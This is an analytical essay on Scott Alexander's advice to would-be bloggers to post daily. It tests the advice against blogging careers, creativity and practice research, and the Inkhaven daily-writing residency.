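# Scott Alexander's advice to would-be bloggers on AI: write a lot

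## What Alexander and Patel said

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who writes about medicine, social science and artificial intelligence. He became known for his blog Slate Star Codex and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack. Before that he posted on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason with fewer biases. In April 2025 he advised people who want to become good bloggers to blog every day.

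Alexander was talking to Dwarkesh Patel, who started an interview podcast while studying computer science and now interviews leading AI researchers and executives. The interview marked the launch on 3 April 2025 of AI 2027, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might outgrow human control. Alexander helped write it with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, about a million people visited its web page in the first few weeks. Alexander had long refused to go on podcasts, and eregis (2025), a listener who wrote up the interview two days later, attributed his change of mind to Patel's reputation and the need to promote the project.

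Patel and Alexander discussed blogging at the end of Patel's episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, after more than two and a half hours on AI. Patel asked how often Alexander discovers a new blogger who really excites him. Alexander said about once a year. He found this odd, given the thousands of people on Substack, and concluded that good blogging is "undersupplied".

He admitted that this was partly a matter of taste, and that there must be good bloggers he doesn't like. But he thought that his wider circle, the people who care about things like the economics of AI, also found about one great new blogger a year, and he doubted that many more were undiscovered. People in that circle still talked about Applied Divinity Studies, a blog whose author had hardly posted for a couple of years.

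The undersupply claim is one well-read man's impression. Nobody in the conversation had counted, and "once a year" depends heavily on how high a standard Alexander sets. He had sounded more positive in an earlier post, *Why Do I Suck?*, where he wrote that there were now many good science bloggers. Both statements can be true if "good" and "exciting" are very different standards, and he said roughly that a year after the podcast.

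### Why there are so few

Patel pressed for a cause. Alexander offered several and talked himself out of nearly all of them.

Alexander first suggested that good bloggers are rare because they need ideas, decent prose and a high output all at once. If so, he reasoned, many people should fall just short, for instance by writing superb posts very rarely, but he could think of only a handful. His example was LouKeep, who published about ten posts that people were still citing years later.

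Later in the conversation he put rough numbers on the idea. Suppose blogging takes five skills and 20% of people have each one. If the skills are independent, so that having one doesn't make a person more or less likely to have another, the share of people with all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125.

Alexander made up the figures to illustrate the point, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that the five skills are independent. The skills probably go together, since someone who reads a great deal is likely to have more ideas and a better ear. If 20% of people have the first skill, half of those have the second, half of those have the third, and so on, then 1 person in 80 has all five (0.2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.0125). If the same 20% of people had every skill, it would be 1 in 5. So the example shows how great bloggers could be rare even if no single skill is, but it can't be used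 to estimate how rare they are.

By the same arithmetic, people who have the other four skills and lack only the high output would be 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00128 of the population, or 1 in 781. That is four LouKeeps for every complete blogger, but Alexander's impression was that there are nowhere near so many. One possible explanation is that people who post twice and stop are very hard to notice, so anyone would undercount them.

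His next candidate was length. He said Twitter, Tumblr and the early blogging site LiveJournal all had many good writers, but perhaps 1% of them ever moved on to long posts. He compared this to an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task it can finish. Maybe some people can write a brilliant comment, or three brilliant paragraphs, but can't write a coherent whole post. Alexander said he has a similar problem, because he writes a normal post easily but anything four times as long turns into a mess of outlines.

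Alexander then remembered that people also write books, journal articles, and essays for magazines such as Works in Progress, some of whose contributors he had never come across as bloggers. He guessed that many times more people have written a good book than currently run a great blog. Editing might explain some of the gap. Kokotajlo wondered whether money did too, but Alexander said books are a terrible way to earn a living and Substack is a much better one. Patel had a less charitable theory about short-form writers. He had met several people who seemed insightful on Twitter but turned out to be idiots, whereas anonymous bloggers tended to have more depth than their blogs showed.

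The remaining factor was courage. Alexander knows people who send him long, well-made emails about his posts but say they could never start a blog when he suggests it. He himself spent about five years on LiveJournal, where few people paid attention, and a year or two on LessWrong before he dared to set up his own blog, and his audience then grew by orders of magnitude. He asked what other career needs seven years of positive feedback before you apply for your first position. Patel thought "courage" was too flattering a word and compared the feeling to that of an aspiring actor at an audition, embarrassed and desperate to be a film star.

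Alexander doubted this too, because many of those shy posters now have Substacks and most of the Substacks have not succeeded. He recalled that even a very large blogging prize brought in only about three extra people. He ended without a theory he believed, but leaned towards some mixture of the multiplication problem and nerves.

He didn't consider that part of the shortage may come from able people spending their time elsewhere. In *Where is the blogosphere?*, humaninvariant describes a small, close circle of mostly economics-minded bloggers that had its own status hierarchy and peaked in the early 2010s, and argues that what remains of it no longer attracts the same talent. If humaninvariant is right, advice on how to practise won't bring those people back.

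### The advice

Patel then asked how someone who isn't yet good at blogging could become good. Alexander answered, "Do it every day, same advice as for everything else." He had published daily for the first year or two of Slate Star Codex, when he was in his twenties, and said he could never keep up that pace now. He said that when he sees a new person blogging every day, it is very rare for the blog to go nowhere or for the person not to get good. He called this his best leading indicator of who will become a good blogger. *The Inkhaven Residency*, which announced a month-long programme whose residents must publish daily or leave, opens with that remark.

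Alexander treated "goes anywhere", which is about readers, as the same outcome as "gets good", which is about skill. A writer can improve for years without being read. Alexander also could notice only people who published their posts where he would see them, so his observation doesn't cover someone who fills a private notebook every morning.

A leading indicator needn't cause what it predicts, as Alexander's five-skill example shows. Someone who posts every day has demonstrated high output and some nerve. If those are two of the five skills, only three remain in doubt, and the chance of having all three is 0.2³, or 1 in 125. On these numbers a daily blogger is 25 times as likely as a random person to have the full set, even if posting has taught them nothing. But 1 in 125 is still far from the "very rare" failure Alexander described. To explain the difference, either the remaining skills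 must be common among people who post daily, or practice must build them, or Alexander must have overlooked the daily bloggers who gave up before he heard of them. He didn't say which, and it makes a large difference to a beginner.

Patel asked what people should do if they want to blog but have little to say, and most of their ideas are shallow or wrong. Alexander allowed that some people are shallow, and he had only condolences for them. But he thought 90% of those who complain of having no ideas have enough. When he reads their tweets or their comments on his blog, or hears them talk about the risks of AI, he finds they have many opinions that they never list as things to write about. Remembering an idea and expanding on it may be another skill that only a fifth of people have.

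He also said that a lot of blogging is reactive. You read somebody else's post, decide it is totally wrong, and explain why. AI 2027 was partly an invitation to do this, written in enough detail that people could object to it and publish their own version.

The 90% estimate doesn't distinguish between having enough ideas for a blog and having enough for a post every day, which is harder. Ozy Brennan writes in *How to succeed on Substack* that finding material for just three to five posts a week takes "absolute obsession", with the writer half taking notes on every book. Alexander later became warier of the reactive method. In *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice*, from April 2026, he complained that bloggers get their opinions from blogs and pass them on to readers who have seen the same blogs. He would rather they brought in facts from their own experience, or at least read the book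 instead of its review. This advice is better for readers, but following it takes longer, which makes a daily schedule harder to keep.

Patel agreed with part of this. He said he was shallow and wrong when he started a blog in college, and that beginners should expect this and keep going. But he told Alexander that he isn't a regular writer and couldn't post every day, and that he spends a week or two on each essay feeling that the whole thing is worthless. The essay listing on his site supports this, with three pieces between 21 April and 2 June 2025, then nothing until December except a July recording of one of them. His posts still do far better than he expects, though Alexander pointed out that Patel brought an audience with him from the podcast.

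Patel gives similar encouragement in his *AMA* episode, a question-and-answer session recorded for the launch of his book *The Scaling Era*. He says he tells every young person who asks what to do with their life to start a blog and become "the Matt Levine of AI", after the finance columnist whom people read for pleasure. He says early work will be bad, but three months of blogging on the side is a small commitment, and most people stop before they have learned anything from the response. He also cites an unnamed famous blogger who finds a new talent about once a year, which everyone else finds about a week later.

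But Patel also says in that episode that he doesn't think people improve much by repeating the same thing, which is in tension with "do it every day". Without some signal of what works, they carry on as before. He credits his own progress mainly to the people he has met through his work, who then teach him things. He says a single post about a trip to China brought him a network of people who know the country. On this account, the number of posts matters less than whether someone worth learning from reads one and gets in touch.

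### A job or a reputation

Patel also argued that people should accept long odds in blogging as they do in start-ups. If you tell your parents you are founding a start-up, he said, they will accept a 1% chance of success because even a failure teaches you something. He said blogging builds a network and develops your ideas, and if it works, you have a dream job for life. He added that making a lot of money from it is not a crazy outcome.

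Alexander guessed, though he had no figures, that the share of new bloggers who end up able to quit their day jobs is a lot lower than the share of founders who succeed. His guess carries some weight because he is one of the bloggers who succeeded. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *How To Blog*, he earns more from Substack subscriptions than he does as a doctor. His guess is also consistent with his enthusiasm for Substack over books, since a platform can pay its successful writers very well and most of its writers next to nothing. A few months later, when he told his readers about Inkhaven in *Open Thread 393*, he warned them that for most people blogging is "a low-reward activity".

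Alexander preferred to aim for a reputation in one's own field, and his model was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist with a long-running blog. When people have a question about quantum computing, they ask Aaronson. Alexander said that probably hundreds of other professors work on the subject, but nobody knows who they are because they don't have blogs. Aaronson kept his job as a professor and became known both in his field and well beyond it. Alexander also said that readers praise and pay him for reading books, so he reads more of them and thinks harder than he otherwise would.

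Aaronson's example is more relevant to some beginners than to others. He had years of expertise that a blog could advertise. A graduate student in machine learning or a civil servant who works on AI policy has some expertise too, though less, so a blog could be worth writing even if it never earns money. Someone with no field yet has less to gain this way.

Patel has since acted on an idea somewhere between the two. In 2026, his *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* offered $20,000 for answers of up to 1,000 words to hard questions about AI, and said openly that he was looking for a research collaborator to hire. Résumés would not have shown him who could think. The essays served as job applications, and one good essay was enough. Patel received more than 600, and the winners he announced were an assistant professor, a start-up founder and a policy student. He introduced only the student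 as a blogger.

### Brilliant and competent bloggers

In April 2026, an aspiring blogger whom Alexander was mentoring at the second Inkhaven reminded him of the "once a year" remark. The first Inkhaven alone had taken in 40 new bloggers, so if the world has room for one a year, the odds look abysmal. Alexander conceded that the remark was perhaps ill-advised and set out to clarify it.

Alexander distinguished two ways of getting people to read you. One is to write brilliantly about anything. He reads Matt Levine's finance newsletter, for example, despite having no interest in finance. The other is to write competently about something that a particular group of people already cares about. If you know some detail of how to train AI models, other people who train models will read you unless your prose is bad enough to drive them off. Perhaps one new brilliant writer appears each year, maybe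 fewer, but dozens of bloggers meet the lower standard.

This narrows the undersupply claim considerably. Alexander rarely finds a writer he would read on any subject, but a beginner doesn't have to be one. The bloggers at Economist Writing Every Day responded by cheerfully placing themselves in the competent group.

The odds are better than the podcast made them sound, but it's unclear by how much. Even if the year's one brilliant newcomer were certain to be among the 40 residents of the first Inkhaven, each resident would have had a 1 in 40 chance on average, and the true figure must be lower because most new bloggers are somewhere else. If three dozen newcomers a year reach the competent standard, 36 times as many people succeed out of the same number of hopefuls. But Alexander gave a yearly rate only for the brilliant ones. His "dozens" may be all the competent bloggers he can think of,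 who emerged over many years, in which case the yearly number is much smaller. He also didn't say how many people try.

The clarification also changes what practice has to achieve. Probably no writing schedule would turn an ordinary writer into Matt Levine, but practice might make their prose good enough not to repel people. It may not give them knowledge that readers want, and daily posting may even leave less time to acquire it.

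Alexander's standard for content is higher than "competent" suggests. On the podcast he said AI models could already imitate his style sentence by sentence better than they could plan a whole post. A year later he told writers to ask themselves what their readers couldn't easily regenerate from a prompt. He listed some reasons for and against marrying young, said the list had taken him thirty seconds, and asked why anyone should read it.

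Alexander's example of a competent writer who succeeds anyway is the Substack blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The prose is clear but unremarkable and the topics are often quite standard, but the blogger goes into each one so earnestly that many of the posts could serve as the reference on their subject. Alexander thinks bloggers could do the same with almost any argument, including the ones people are sick of. He wrote that everybody has a view on whether immigrants commit more crime, but hardly any blogger has tried to work out why the answer seems to differ between Europe and the United States.

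## Evidence from bloggers' careers

Patel and Alexander disagreed about how a blogger gets readers. Patel said the "slow, compounding growth of a fan base is fake". He argued that when somebody publishes something really good, everyone who matters to that writer reads it almost at once. His main example was *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on the approach of superhuman AI that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024.

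Alexander disagreed. He said he remembered Slate Star Codex's traffic rising very gradually over about three years and then levelling off. He estimated that about 1% of a viral post's readers became regular readers, so building a following took dozens of such posts. He guessed that by the end as many old readers were leaving as new ones were arriving. He hadn't looked at the figures recently, and said he wished he had.

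A beginner who believes Patel should probably spend months on one excellent piece, but one who believes Alexander needs many posts that do well and so has to keep writing after the first success.

### How a following grows

Alexander's description is enough to build a simple model, though every number except his 1% is illustrative. Suppose a blogger has two hits a month, each hit brings 50,000 new readers, the retention rate (the share of a post's new readers who become regulars) is 1%, and 5% of regulars leave each month. The hits add 2 × 50,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 regulars a month. The following levels off at 20,000, where the 5% who leave each month equal the 1,000 who join. A blogger who starts with no regulars has 20,000 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) after n months, or about 9,200 after one year and 16,800 after three.

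This growth is slow and doesn't compound. The blogger gains most in the first month and a little less every month after that. Growth would compound only if existing readers brought in new ones, for instance by sharing posts, so that hits got bigger as the audience did. That probably happens to some extent, and it makes the beginning harder than in the model, since a blogger with no readers to share posts is unlikely to get 50,000 visitors twice in the first month.

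Alexander and Patel could both be right. Suppose a single work reaches a million new people and 1% of them stay. Its author immediately gains 10,000 regular readers, more than the blogger with two hits a month gathers in a year. But if the author publishes nothing else and 5% of those readers leave each month, about 5,400 remain after a year and 1,600 after three years.

The best public check on Alexander's memory uses comments instead of visits. For Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an anonymous reader collected about 1.8 million comments from 2,460 of Alexander's posts. Comments per post started low in 2013, rose sharply in 2014 and 2015, peaked in April 2016, and then settled at around 400 to 600 for three years. The timing fits Alexander's account quite well, but the shape fits less well because he remembered a fairly constant rise and the comments follow an S-curve, as they would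 if readers were bringing in readers. Comments are only a rough guide to readership, since a lively discussion attracts more of them. The reader also thinks Alexander's best run of posts came mostly in 2014. If so, the discussion was still growing more than a year after he wrote the posts people now remember.

A day of heavy traffic may not add many regular readers. *The Yearly Sift 2020* (2020) reports that a 2011 post on The Weekly Sift, a political blog, drew over 50,000 page views in a day, which was still the blog's record. If 1% of the visitors had stayed, the blog would have gained at most about 500 regular readers. For a long time, the post had more than twice the hits of others the blogger thought more substantial. The blogger suspected that its formulaic title, "Six True Things Politicians Can't Say", had attracted the visitors, and resisted writing a sequel with six more.

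Most viral posts by news outlets also seem to have little lasting effect on engagement. Sangiorgio, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the effect of viral news on social media engagement*, studied 1,126 Facebook pages and 758 YouTube channels run by news organisations in four European countries. They counted a Facebook post as viral if its shares per follower and its total interactions were both more than three standard deviations above the page's norm. They then compared engagement over the next few weeks with a prediction based on the preceding weeks. Only about 3,000 of some 9,500 viral Facebook posts were followed by a statistically significant change in engagement within two weeks, and across the two platforms falls were slightly more common than rises. The effects that appeared fastest also faded fastest.

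Alexander could take a little comfort from this. A few hundred new regular readers would hardly show in the engagement of a large news outlet, so the study could easily miss a retention rate of 1%. The method may also produce some of the falls, because a page that was growing before its hit and then levels off will look as if it has declined.

The evidence better supports Patel on who gets hits. According to *Followers do not dictate the virality of news outlets on social media* (2024), a Facebook news page's size didn't determine its chance of growing in the short term, though follower numbers mattered more over longer periods. An unknown writer can therefore have a hit, but a post that is very popular by a small page's standards may still reach few people.

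### Works that spread at once

When Patel made his argument, he predicted that *AI 2027* would become very popular because it was so good, and it did. In its round-up of reactions, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project counted about a million early visitors to the web page and 166,000 views of Patel's interview. According to 80,000 Hours, later video versions got millions of views.

But Kokotajlo and Alexander were already well known before AI 2027. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI that Alexander considered almost exactly right (Kokotajlo thought he was overselling it). In 2024 Kokotajlo made national news by refusing to promise not to criticise OpenAI, even though he expected the refusal to cost him a fortune in shares. Alexander had a large readership, and in *AI Futures Blogging And AMA* on Astral Codex Ten he told his readers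 that most of his writing on AI would probably move to the team's blog for a while. The team also planned its publicity, and its members went on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, Glenn Beck's show and several others, and spoke at Harvard and OpenAI.

It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. Patel's interview can't account for most of the traffic, because even if every view had been a different person who then visited the site, they would have been only a sixth of the visitors. Plenty of projects with well-known authors and a publicity plan still fail, and the scenario was probably unusual enough to deserve much of the credit. But nobody knows how many people would have read the same text by an unknown author who couldn't get on a podcast.

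*Situational Awareness* is a better example for Patel, since he said Aschenbrenner hadn't spent years building a fan base. Alexander replied that he didn't know how much publicity the essays had received. Some of it came from Patel, and a writer without an audience can reach readers through someone else's. In a progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel called Aschenbrenner a friend and said their episode had done better than some with the heads of famous companies.

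The same thing happened on a smaller scale to Jacob Falkovich, who started a blog in 2015. He had learned that Alexander and Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, had both practised for years on lesser-known blogs, and he planned to do the same until 2020 and then start a new one. The plan lasted three weeks, until Alexander linked to his post about why China's football team is so bad and thousands of people arrived in one day. Falkovich got readers quickly because an established blogger liked one of his posts, so he had to practise in public.

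Patel's own start was slow. When he finished college, his podcast had a few hundred listeners. One of them, Anil Varanasi, gave him $10,000 to work on it for six months, and later told him, half joking, that this was among the biggest regrets of his life. Jeff Bezos's praise for one of his blog posts persuaded Patel to put off quitting for a couple of months. He says he was "2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years", and he now has hundreds of thousands of listeners. The early episodes may not have been good enough to take off, but in that case he needed years of obscurity to make good ones, which feels much the same as slow growth to a beginner.

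Alexander's three years began after about seven years on LiveJournal and LessWrong, so they show how an experienced writer with some existing admirers gained readers. Someone starting from scratch will probably take longer, unless they get a link like Falkovich's.

All these cases suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a practice only by the people who succeeded with it. Suppose 50 bloggers become well known and 40 of them posted daily. If 80 people tried posting daily, half of them succeeded, but if 4,000 tried it, 1% did. The list of well-known bloggers would be identical either way. Patel's argument has the same problem, because he can't name the excellent essays that nobody read.

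### Why daily bloggers turn out good

If Alexander is right that people who blog every day nearly always get good, practice may be improving them. Or they may write no better than before but publish so much that some posts are bound to be good, and readers remember those. There may also be a selection effect, where able people enjoy writing enough to do it every day and everyone else gives up.

A beginner has reason to care which explanation is right. If bloggers improve through practice, their average post should get better with time. If writing more only gives them more chances at a good post, the average stays flat while their best post so far gets better. If prolific bloggers succeed because they were already able, forcing yourself to post daily only lets you find out whether you are one of the able people.

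The psychologist Dean Simonton's research suggests that having more chances matters a great deal. He spent two decades comparing how much creative people produced with how much of it succeeded. According to *Not Quite Equal Odds*, his equal-odds rule is that the number of successful ideas is proportional to the number of ideas. If 5% of a blogger's posts are hits and practice doesn't improve that rate, a weekly blogger can expect two or three hits a year and a daily blogger about 18. Over a month, the daily blogger has a 79% chance of at least one hit from 30 posts, compared with 19% for someone who writes four.

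Simonton's later paper *Scientific Creativity* gives a reason to expect this. A creative idea has to meet several criteria, and if its scores on them multiply, most ideas end up near zero and a very few score extremely high. Alexander's five-skill argument applies the same reasoning to bloggers. Anyone who wants more good ideas has to accept proportionately more bad ones. Falkovich found it hard to tell them apart in advance. Some of his favourite posts got little attention, while others he considered almost throwaways got tens of thousands of views.

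Later researchers have mostly tested the rule on short tasks. In *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity*, Jung, Wertz and colleagues (2015) gave 246 people a divergent-thinking test, which asks for as many ideas as possible on a simple prompt, and had judges rate the creativity of the answers. People who gave more answers also tended to give more creative ones. But in *Not Quite Equal Odds*, the strength of this link depended on how open people were to new experience, so extra output may help some people more than others.

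Researchers can also create a link between quantity and quality by accident if they measure quality by adding up the citations of all of a scientist's papers, since more papers will almost automatically mean more citations. The hit ratio, which *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* defines as total quality divided by the number of works, avoids this problem. Under equal odds, the ratio should be about the same for prolific and unprolific people.

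The rule also compares people who work at their own natural pace, whereas Alexander advises bloggers to speed up. A blogger who switches from one post a week to seven has a seventh of the time for each. If a week's work has a 5% chance of being a hit and a day's work has a 1% chance, seven daily posts give about 0.07 expected hits, slightly more than the weekly post's 0.05. Daily posting produces more hits only if each post has more than a seventh of the weekly post's chance. That is probably true of funny observations and sharp replies, but probably not of effortposts, which take days of research, because a seventh of the research may produce nothing worth reading. Falkovich ignores the usual advice to write every day and says about 80% of his writing comes in sittings of several hours.

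### Practice and talent

People's best creative work doesn't tend to come late in their careers, which is when it should come if practice steadily improved them. The older random-impact rule held that a person's best works can fall anywhere in a career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) revised that rule by showing that hits cluster. Most people have at least one burst of unusually successful work, and usually only one. It found no sign that people produced more during these bursts. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) confirmed the clustering with another database of scientific papers. Garimella and West (2019), in *Hot Streaks on Social Media*, also found it on Twitter, where a user's impact tends to build up before their most successful tweet and fall off afterwards.

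These studies measure attention rather than skill, and they mostly follow people who were already competent. They are consistent with a new blogger improving a lot in the first hundred posts, but they count against the idea that the improvement continues indefinitely.

Alexander's career fits this. His readers often ask why he no longer writes as he did between 2013 and 2016. When he surveyed them, most thought the quality was about the same, and those who saw a difference leaned towards "worse". He thinks he is wiser than he was in his twenties. But he started Slate Star Codex at 28 with a backlog of ideas, and had written up most of them after about five hundred essays. Publishing often may have made him fluent, but it certainly used up his ideas faster than he could replace them.

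Evidence from other fields suggests that practice explains part of the differences in people's performance, often a small part. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies with about 11,000 participants. Deliberate practice, meaning structured work aimed at improving a particular skill, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance at games, about a fifth in music and sport, around 5% in education and 1% or less in professions.

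Blogging is probably closer to a profession than to chess, since feedback is slow and nobody agrees on what good blogging is. But the low figures don't mean that practice is useless. If everyone practised equally, practice would explain none of the variation between them, even if they had all improved enormously. Publishing a post is also deliberate practice only if the writer is trying to fix something. Patel is a decent example of someone who did learn from writing. He says his interviews about AI became far better after he wrote an essay on whether making models bigger would keep improving them.

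Selection is hard to rule out because output depends on ability. *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* describes a standard model in which the chance that someone produces a work in a given period is proportional to their current ability. Another model adds tenacity as a factor. Someone who posts every day was therefore probably able, tenacious or both to begin with.

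Alexander made the best case for selection ten years before he told people to blog every day. In his 2015 essay *The Parable Of The Talents*, he argued that much of intellectual achievement is innate. At school he won state-wide essay contests without really trying, but had to work very hard for a C− in calculus. He and his younger brother both took piano lessons. His brother became a professor of music at 25, while Alexander switched to the violin and played it badly. Alexander didn't think his brother had practised much harder than he had until well after his brother began to succeed.

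By 2015 Alexander had written a few hundred to a few thousand words almost every day for ten years, and he said it had taken "exactly zero willpower". He knew other people who resolved to write two hundred words a day and gave up after a week. He used to tell people who asked how to write to transcribe their thoughts exactly as they sounded in their heads, but he found that this doesn't work for other people. His advice to write daily could have the same problem.

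The essay still gives practice a role. Alexander's brother played well, people praised him, so he practised more and played better still. Alexander says his own writing developed the same way. If that's right, practice does build skill, but talent and early praise determine who keeps practising, and Alexander's leading indicator identifies people already in this cycle. A deadline or a friend who likes your posts might keep you writing through a bad patch, but neither is likely to help someone who hates every minute of it. In 2015 Alexander's rule for himself was that if he had to go uphill every step of the way, it was okay to admit mediocrity and do something else.

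## Evidence from Inkhaven, where residents publish every day

Ben Pace works for Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. In the summer of 2025 he invited about 30 people to spend November at Lighthaven, publishing a blog post every day. Pace's *The Inkhaven Residency* opens with Alexander's remark about bloggers who chose to post every day. Pace was going to require his residents to do so, which makes the residency the closest anyone has come to a trial of Alexander's advice.

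Residents had to publish at least 500 words by midnight every day for 30 days or leave. Pace had seen fellowships, some lasting years, that produced almost no public writing. He thought people who never publish can fool themselves about how good their work would be. He didn't expect thirty great posts from anyone, and noted that not all of Slate Star Codex's roughly 1,500 posts were classics. He thought some residents could write something quick on most days and use the spare hours to redraft a more ambitious essay.

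Pace chose residents mostly on the one to five pieces of writing that applicants considered their best. Attending in April 2026 cost $2,000, plus at least $1,500 for a room, though about half of the first cohort had received financial aid. *Inkhaven 2 retrospective* puts one April resident's total spending, including flights and food, at about $5,000.

More than 20 established writers came to advise the first cohort, including Alexander, Aaronson and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Residents were slow to ask for their feedback. Ten days in, only 27 of the 41 residents had submitted anything through Pace's feedback form, and only 13 submissions had gone to Alexander, who is known for replying with a whole essay. About half the residents skipped the feedback circles Pace had assigned them to. If Patel is right that people don't improve by repetition without some signal of what works, many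 residents were skipping the feedback they needed to improve.

### Finishing the month

All 41 residents finished, although one published a 300-word post on the last day as an experiment in breaking the rules.

*Halfhaven virtual blogger camp* (2025) offered an online alternative to Inkhaven for people who couldn't take a month off. Participants had October and November to publish 30 posts of at least 500 words, with feedback only from one another. Seven of the 23 participants reached the target, according to *Halfhaven Digest 6 + Retrospective*, and the average was 13.1 posts. The organiser didn't finish either.

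One of the seven wondered how much of Inkhaven's better record came from the encouraging surroundings, how much from writing full time and how much from the threat of expulsion. Self-selection must have helped too, since people who expect to fail don't usually pay to attend. At least one person who wanted a gentler schedule decided not to come when Pace refused to allow it.

Daily posting, Alexander's leading indicator, is less informative at Inkhaven than among people who post on their own. Most of Halfhaven's volunteers couldn't sustain half his recommended pace for two months, so a stranger who has posted daily for a year has outlasted most people who try. At Inkhaven everybody posted daily, so doing so didn't distinguish anyone. *In Favor of Inkhaven-But-Less* treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Posting daily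 is a sign of ability only if people do it of their own accord, rather than because it is 11.50 pm and the rules require it.

Pace surveyed the residents at the end of the month and received 39 replies, 36 of them by the time he wrote up the results. Residents rated the "30 posts in 30 days" format 6.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 7, and on balance it had neither pleasantly surprised nor disappointed them. They liked the month better than the format. When Pace asked for the best thing about the month, 19 answers were about writing and 16 were about the other people.

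He also asked residents how much they had grown in various ways. Most of the ratings were fairly high, but those for idea generation and articulation were lower. One resident explained that they had arrived with plenty of ideas and had come to write them up. On these questions 1 meant "no change", so residents could not report that their prose had got worse, and anyone who chose 4 to be polite counted as having improved. They also answered at the end of an intense month with new friends, when few people would want to conclude that they had learned nothing.

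The follow-up is more informative because it counts posts. When Pace announced the April 2026 cohort, 30 of the 41 residents (73%) had continued to share new posts in the Inkhaven chat group since 2 December 2025, at an average of about one a week. That covers less than four months, and some of the others may have been blogging without sharing their links. There is no figure for how often the 41 posted before they came, and several were already established bloggers. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the residency greatly increased the output of the 30 or whether they had already been writing about once a week.

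### Filler and effortposts

Pace hoped residents would write something quick and save their energy for something better, but that mostly didn't happen. Around the tenth day, 24 of the 35 people who answered his question had no finished post in reserve, and about a fifth of posts were going up after 11 pm. In April the share was 30%, according to henryaj's *Opinionated advice on doing Inkhaven*. Someone who finishes today's post at midnight with nothing ready for tomorrow can't spend three days on research.

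Several residents complained about the daily rule in the survey. One held back most posts on sensitive subjects because there was no time to be careful. Another got stuck writing a single post of 600 to 1,200 words each day, and a third admitted to publishing a lot of filler. *Inkhaven: 30 Days, 30 Memories* credits the rule with making everything else effective, but says it pushed the author, a resident, into splitting long pieces into short ones.

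Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, had a more discouraging experience, described in *Ruby's Inkhaven Retrospective*. Ruby's series on some new ideas about why people reason so differently flopped, while posts about motor racing, written as filler on days when the hard writing was too much, did better than expected. Ruby published the series in instalments while still working out the ideas, did almost no editing, and suspected that writing one long post would have forced the whole argument to be coherent.

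But Ruby had seen the same thing before Inkhaven, when a post written in four hours outdid one that took much longer, so the daily deadline can't be the only cause. Posts that are easy to write are often about things that are easy to understand, and more people will vote for those.

At first Pace had little patience with requests for a slower schedule. He calculated that someone who types 40 words a minute needs 12.5 minutes to write 500 words. A reader pointed out that typing isn't writing. By day 12, in *8 Questions for the Future of Inkhaven*, Pace was asking whether daily publishing was right. Several fiction writers had told him that they were writing non-fiction instead because a story takes them a few days. He imagined a "Weekhaven" in which each resident would write one effortpost of at least 3,500 words a week. This matches the total for seven 500-word posts, but residents would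 have time to research and restructure their work. *Thinkhaven* goes further and proposes a daily 500-word research journal, which needn't reach any conclusions, plus a 2,500-word effortpost every two weeks.

One resident replied to Pace that publishing daily was excellent. They had already passed the goals they came with and expected to grow less on a weekly schedule. Another commenter compared it to learning to shoot a basketball, where you might practise distance and angle separately before combining them. Most would-be bloggers fail because they never finish anything, so they should learn to finish things before worrying about quality. This argument is good for someone with a folder full of drafts, but much less persuasive for someone who already publishes regularly and whose posts are shallow.

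A Halfhaven participant defended speed with a well-known story from the book *Art & Fear*. In it, a ceramics teacher grades half the class by the total weight of their pots and the other half on a single perfect pot, and the best pots all come from the first half. The story comes with no data, and failure is usually easier to see in a pot than in a blog post. Ruby's coaches, for example, praised posts that readers then ignored.

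Halfhaven's organiser changed the rules because the old ones encouraged people to write short posts or split long ones. Under *Halfhaven Forever*, participants in 2026 collect 30 points in three months, and a post needs 250n² + 250n words to earn n points. So 500 words earn one point, 1,500 earn two and 3,000 earn three. Someone calculated that Alexander published 18 posts worth 43 points in the last three months of 2025, leaving out open threads, link round-ups and the like. He would have passed easily under the new rules, but the original Halfhaven pace would have required 45 posts, and Inkhaven would have expelled him within days.

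### Exhaustion

Publishing every day is a bad idea for some people. One commenter on Pace's announcement used to take part in NaNoWriMo, the November novel-writing challenge that partly inspired Inkhaven, and once came away from it not wanting to write fiction for a long time. A post a week suited the commenter far better, because they tended to think of improvements a couple of days after an essay seemed finished.

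Pace accepts that Inkhaven isn't for everyone. He could think of about two residents who couldn't write anything they were proud of in a day and later took much of their work offline. One resident, probably one of them, was still glad to have come. Others reported brain fog or found the last week extraordinarily hard. After the survey, Pace thought he would probably move the deadline to earlier in the day, but in April it was still midnight. Halfhaven's organiser responded to calls for a gentler schedule by saying that both programmes were meant to be extreme rather than sustainable, in the hope of starting something that would continue at a normal pace. The follow-up of the first cohort fits that hope reasonably well.

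### More than readers could take in

Forty-one people who publish daily produce about 1,230 posts in a month. Most of the residents used Substack, but LessWrong still grew from 477 posts to 749, and from 1.0 million words to 1.46 million. The increase came from 21 residents, coaches and visiting writers, plus three people who followed their example from home. If everyone else wrote as much as usual, the extra posts averaged about 1,700 words, well above the minimum.

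The LessWrong team was pleased that median karma, the score readers give a post by voting, fell only from 16 to 13 for people outside Inkhaven. That is still a drop of nearly a fifth, and since these writers had presumably not become any worse, the most likely explanation is that readers had less attention for each post. One reader was extremely glad when the month ended. Another approved of the exercise but considered unsubscribing from several participants because of the quality. A blogger who practises in public can lose regular readers this way, a risk that private practice doesn't carry.

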